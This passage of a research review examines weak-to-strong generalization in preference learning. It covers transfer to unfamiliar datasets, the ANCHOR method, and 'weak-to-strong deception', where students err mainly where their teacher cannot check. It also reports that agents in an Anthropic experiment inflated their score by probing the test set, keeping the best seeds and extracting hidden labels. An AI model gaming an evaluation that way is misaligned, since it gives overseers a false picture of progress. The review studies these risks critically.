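Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches an error close to zero while it still disagrees with a substantial share of the weak labels. When they continued training until the student fitted all the weak labels, its error rose again to about the teacher's. With less data, however, a student that fits every weak label by memorising noise can still do well on new inputs, provided the dataset isn't too small.

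In this problem, however, the easy signal never favors the wrong answer, so the teacher's errors are guesses. If polite answers were often wrong, the teacher's preference for them would be a bias that the student could easily learn. Stopping training early helps only if the student learns the truth faster than the errors, but it may well learn a preference for length or politeness first.

#### Regularisation

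Training can also constrain the student so that fitting the errors in the weak labels increases the overall loss. The confidence loss did this on text classification by rewarding the student for keeping to its own predictions. In DPO, the constant $\beta$ plays a similar role because a high value keeps the student close to its reference model.

Tao and Li tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5. They describe a similar trend for weak and human labels, with gold reward high at 0.05 and 0.1 and falling as $\beta$ rose further. A higher $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference model, so if the weakly labelled student were mainly learning errors during DPO, one would expect a higher $\beta$ to help it, or at least to hurt it less than the human-labelled student. But the reference model had already gone through SFT on the teacher's choices, so staying close to it doesn't shield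 the student from the teacher's influence.

Their student was also limited in other ways. It saw the data only once in each stage, and DPO updated only a small set of added weights. Their results therefore can't show how the same labels would affect a student that could fit them completely.

#### Prior knowledge

The truth is probably easier for the student to learn than the errors because of what it already knows from pretraining. To look for this knowledge inside the student, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, using true labels. It reached an average accuracy of 72% on a subset of their text tasks. The same kind of classifier reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. So fine-tuning on weak labels, many of them wrong, had made the right answers easier to read from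 the student's activations. The classifier trained after this fine-tuning was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, which suggests that the student had learned more than its answers showed.

On human preferences, they tried to bring out such knowledge by first training the student on the text of all the answers, good and bad, without labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment again required true labels. Tao and Li's SFT stage also trains the student on answer text, but only on the answers the teacher chose.

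A student's prior knowledge can correct its teacher's errors only where that knowledge is right, and Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes. If a large student comes out of pretraining with the same bias toward long or confident answers as its teacher, its prior knowledge will not counteract the labels that reward them.

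## Do the gains hold on new data and where the teacher cannot judge?

In the broadest test on preference data, students kept their lead over their weak teachers when both judged pairs from unfamiliar datasets. But both could be much less accurate on those pairs, sometimes barely better than chance. On questions the teacher can't judge, a student can get worse even while its average score improves. One attempt to apply a promising method at production scale produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

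### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). On each dataset, they trained a small reward model on the original labels and used it to teach a student with eight billion parameters. The teachers were a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, each paired with a student from its own family. They tested each teacher and student on new pairs from the same dataset (the source) and, with no further training, on the other two datasets in its category. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

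The datasets differ a lot even within a category. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. The label sources also differ. People picked one of two answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback.

Let $A_t(E)$ and $A_s(E)$ be the teacher's and student's accuracy on dataset $E$, after both have learned from source $S$. The raw gain is then $A_s(S) - A_t(S)$, and Le and colleagues add two measures for a new dataset $T$:

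$$\text{gain on new data} = A_s(T) - A_t(T)$$

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{gain on new data} - \max\big(0,\; A_t(S) - A_s(S)\big)$$

Net transfer is lower when a student has fallen behind its teacher on the source data, even if it does well elsewhere. This happened with SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons to help the weak one choose its labels. A Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 led its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but trailed it by 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.72.

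Le and colleagues argue that success on the source dataset can be misleading. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless led its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but only 0.52 on RAIL. A student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1,537.5%, but its net transfer to Anthropic Harmless was −0.39. These two examples are weak evidence, because accuracies varied by up to 0.8 points between seeds. The first student also led its teacher by 2.05 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, more than on its source dataset.

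The averages give a different picture. These are the students' leads over their teachers in percentage points, calculated from all the accuracies that Le and colleagues published:

| Student's training | Lead on the source | Lead on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Weak labels with the confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| SEAM | −6.5 | 0.8 |
| Original labels | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The student trained on plain weak labels had twice as large a lead over its teacher on new data, and it beat the teacher in 22 of the 24 tests. The lead also grew for the student trained on original labels, so the likely reason is that a larger model handles unfamiliar pairs better, whichever labels it was trained on.

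A lead over the teacher is worth little if the teacher is close to guessing, however. With HelpSteer3 as the source, the Llama models had these accuracies:

| Tested on | Teacher | Student, weak labels | Student, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (source) | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student kept most of its lead over the teacher but was barely useful. The same large model reached 72.6% when trained on that dataset's own labels.

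Most of this loss would have occurred with the original labels too. On new data, students trained on plain weak labels fell 6.4 points short, on average, of a large model trained on the original labels of the test dataset. Students trained on the original labels of the source fell 5.2 points short, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 points. Weak labels lowered scores by 1.0 points on the source, so they did little more damage on new data than on familiar data. Individual cases varied widely, though, and in the table above the weak labels lowered the score on Anthropic Helpful by 6.6 points.

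### Anchoring the student to its pretrained self

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token, towards features specific to the source dataset. Features that it learned in pretraining and that would have worked elsewhere may get lost. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty for drifting from it:

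$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\big(D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\big), \qquad D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the usual loss on the weak labels, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two answers. The vectors $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$, each of length $d$, are the final-layer hidden states of the student and the frozen copy for token $t$ of an answer. The penalty has a small weight, $\lambda = 0.0001$, so the student can still adapt to the labels.

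Anchored students outperformed their teachers by an average of 2.3 points on the source data and 3.4 on new data, almost as much as students trained on the original labels did. Le and colleagues count ANCHOR as best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other weak-label methods. That count overstates the number of separate successes, because net transfer equals the gain on new data whenever the student hasn't fallen behind its teacher on the source data. In a more practical test, Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 chose the best of four UltraFeedback answers 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without.

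Le and colleagues have some evidence for their explanation. They froze the students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to the students' hidden states, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier was right 60.0% of the time with the anchored student's hidden states and 55.1% with the plain student's. On UltraFeedback, the difference was only 0.9 points. Less drift wasn't always better, since the strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest to the pretrained ones but gave worse results. Penalising changes to the student's weights, rather than its hidden states, worked better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues don't claim drift is the only cause, because their datasets differ in prompts, answer style and labelling all at once.

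The clearest failure is a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring, which scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its teacher. Without anchoring, the student matched the teacher at 59.4%, so anchoring made the result worse. The student trained on original labels also fell below the teacher, at 58.4%, which suggests that the two datasets reward different things. Neither stronger anchoring nor anchoring the middle layers fixed this.

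### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In those tests, the teacher labelled pairs from the dataset it had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes a harder case, in which the teacher labels unfamiliar data. In its image experiment, the teacher was a small image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. It labelled photographs that had been distorted in 19 different ways, as a bad camera might distort them. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

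The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. Training begins with examples on which all the teachers agree, so that the student doesn't favour whichever teacher it resembles at the start. In a preference experiment, the teachers learned from helpfulness pairs and then labelled harmlessness pairs. The student trained with a version of DPO adapted to several teachers. The paper reports a 33% improvement over the best alternative method on preference alignment. That result compares methods of training the student, so it doesn't show whether the student surpassed its teachers.

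Another approach is to throw away labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's hidden states whether each label is correct, and the student learns only from labels predicted to be correct. On tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes exceeded training on true labels. The network can learn from right answers in those tasks, but with preferences it would learn to predict agreement with labels that are themselves noisy.

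### Weak-to-strong deception

A student might behave well where its teacher can check it but badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. They looked for it in students that had to learn harmlessness from weak labels while a second goal conflicted with it.

They took three sets of 4,000 pairs from a public harmlessness dataset, one to train the teacher, one to collect weak labels and one to test the student. In the "explicit conflict" version, an extra term in the loss pushed the student further towards the harmful answer whenever it already favoured that answer. In the more realistic "implicit conflict" version, the student also trained on 4,000 human-labelled pairs about helpfulness. A third student, trained only for harmlessness, was the baseline.

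Yang and colleagues trained a copy of each model on human labels. They counted a pair as known to a model if its copy gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then collected the pairs that the baseline student got right and the conflicted student got wrong. The deception score is the share of these pairs that were known to the large model but not to the teacher.

For reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest teacher. The pattern also appeared when the students received only the teacher's choices and trained with DPO or SimPO, a related method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. Scores generally rose with the gap in ability between teacher and student. Runs with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters showed the same trend,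 though each experiment was run only once because of the cost.

#### Is it deception?

The word suggests intent, but the score only measures where errors fall. Suppose the student loses 100 correct verdicts because of the second goal, and 30 of them are on pairs that it knows and its teacher doesn't. The score is then 0.3. If such pairs make up 30% of those the baseline student got right, random losses would produce the same score. A very weak teacher knows little, so this share could be large.

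Yang and colleagues partly address this. With the largest GPT-2 model as teacher, the deception score rose faster than the share of such pairs as student size increased, especially under explicit conflict. Random losses alone would not explain that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may detect which questions its teacher can't judge.

A simpler explanation is that a teacher's labels are least reliable on pairs it doesn't know, so the student probably learns the right verdicts there less firmly, and a competing goal can overturn them more easily. The explicit conflict would add to this because it acts only where the student already favours the wrong answer, which wrong labels make more common.

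One experiment suggests that wrong labels aren't the whole cause. When Yang and colleagues gave students only correct and confident labels, the deception scores didn't fall. But those students had no harmlessness training on the pairs their teacher found difficult, so their verdicts on those pairs may still have been easy to overturn. Yang and colleagues also found losses in the same area without any conflicting goal, and acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in that case.

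Passing the labels through a model of intermediate size lowered the scores and raised accuracy, but it didn't remove the problem.

#### Students that judged worse than their teachers

An appendix to the same paper gives more direct evidence on whether preference-trained students outperform their teachers. With SimPO, students taught by the two smallest GPT-2 models were less accurate than their teachers on the harmlessness pairs. Students with better teachers still didn't consistently outperform them, but the reward-model students usually outperformed theirs.

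SimPO trains on the same per-token score that the test used, so this is a fair measure of judgement. The DPO results are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues scored those answers by total log-probability divided by a constant, without subtracting the reference model's log-probability, and this favours short answers. Neither result contradicts Tao and Li's finding that students write well after training on weak labels, but the SimPO result is a reason not to assume that they also judge well.

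#### What later work does about it

Later papers mostly treat weak-to-strong deception as an open risk. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question, and so whether it needs a weak label. The paper lists deception among its limitations because the classifier might not be fully reliable in much stronger models.

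Osooli and colleagues suggest using the variation in the student's scores as an early warning of confident errors where the teacher is unsure. They also derive a limit on the student's error that needs none of the special conditions of the earlier misfit theorem:

$$\sqrt{\text{student's error}} \le \sqrt{\text{teacher's error}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}}$$

If the teacher's mean squared error is 4 and the misfit is 1, the student's error could be as high as 9. Under Charikar and colleagues' conditions, it would be at most 3 for the same misfit.

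In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the weak model an easier job, which is to suggest improvements to the strong model's answer rather than choose between answers. On 60 competition maths problems, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.7% on its first attempt and 75.0% after criticism, a gain of two problems. The critic, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, solved only 40.0% by itself.

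On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a model with 14 billion parameters gained much more, with the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts rising from 77.8% to 90.8%. But it still reached 88.0% when given a critique that, where possible, had been chosen for earlier turning a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the gain therefore probably came from having a second try. Jin and colleagues train only on critiques that lead to a correct answer. This requires a way to know which answers are correct, which is missing where the teacher can't judge.

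### How a better average can hide a worse student

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pairs, the teacher can judge 800 reasonably well and can only guess on the other 200.

| | Pairs the teacher can judge (800) | Pairs it cannot judge (200) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75% | 50% | 70.0% |
| Student | 82% | 40% | 73.6% |

The student leads the teacher by 3.6 points overall, and its PGR is positive as long as the ceiling is above 70%. On the 200 difficult pairs, however, its accuracy is below the 50% expected from chance. If pairs like these made up half of the data in use, the student's accuracy would be 61% and the teacher's would be 62.5%.

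Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the problem only if the labels for the difficult pairs were trustworthy. If the test's labelers are also guessing on those pairs, any student will score about 50% there, and this student will look as good as its teacher. Experiments with small models avoid this because someone more capable than the teacher can supply the labels, but that isn't possible when the student is more capable than every available judge.

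### Tests closer to production scale

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for better ways to train a student on weak labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The agents tried to maximise PGR on chat preferences, measured on held-out pairs from the training datasets and on pairs from two other datasets.

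Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, for about $18,000. So by this measure, the student judged nearly as well as if it had trained on the true labels.

That figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were also using the test set to guide their search. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also extracted true labels by changing one uncertain prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. To see what carried over, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to checking maths answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for that task.

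Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 78% with the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method prompts the untrained student in several different wordings to choose the better answer, then estimates how reliable each weak label is from the teacher's confidence and the student's preference. It then trains the student on the corrected labels. With Sonnet, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise, because the model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, by having the model choose A or B in a single token, so the result doesn't rule out a gain at this scale.

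Most of the students in these preference experiments have between four and eight billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion. The companies behind the leading systems don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't compare them with the students by size, but the gap in ability is clear. Opus 4.6 could run the whole research project, while the student it trained was a base model small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. Sonnet 4.0 is much closer to current systems, though it too was behind the frontier by late 2026.

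Small-scale results could overstate or understate the gains for larger models. Afzali and colleagues' gains tended to shrink as their students grew. If that trend continues, the published results are too optimistic for frontier models. But Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because their models were too small, and they think these methods might work with more capable models.
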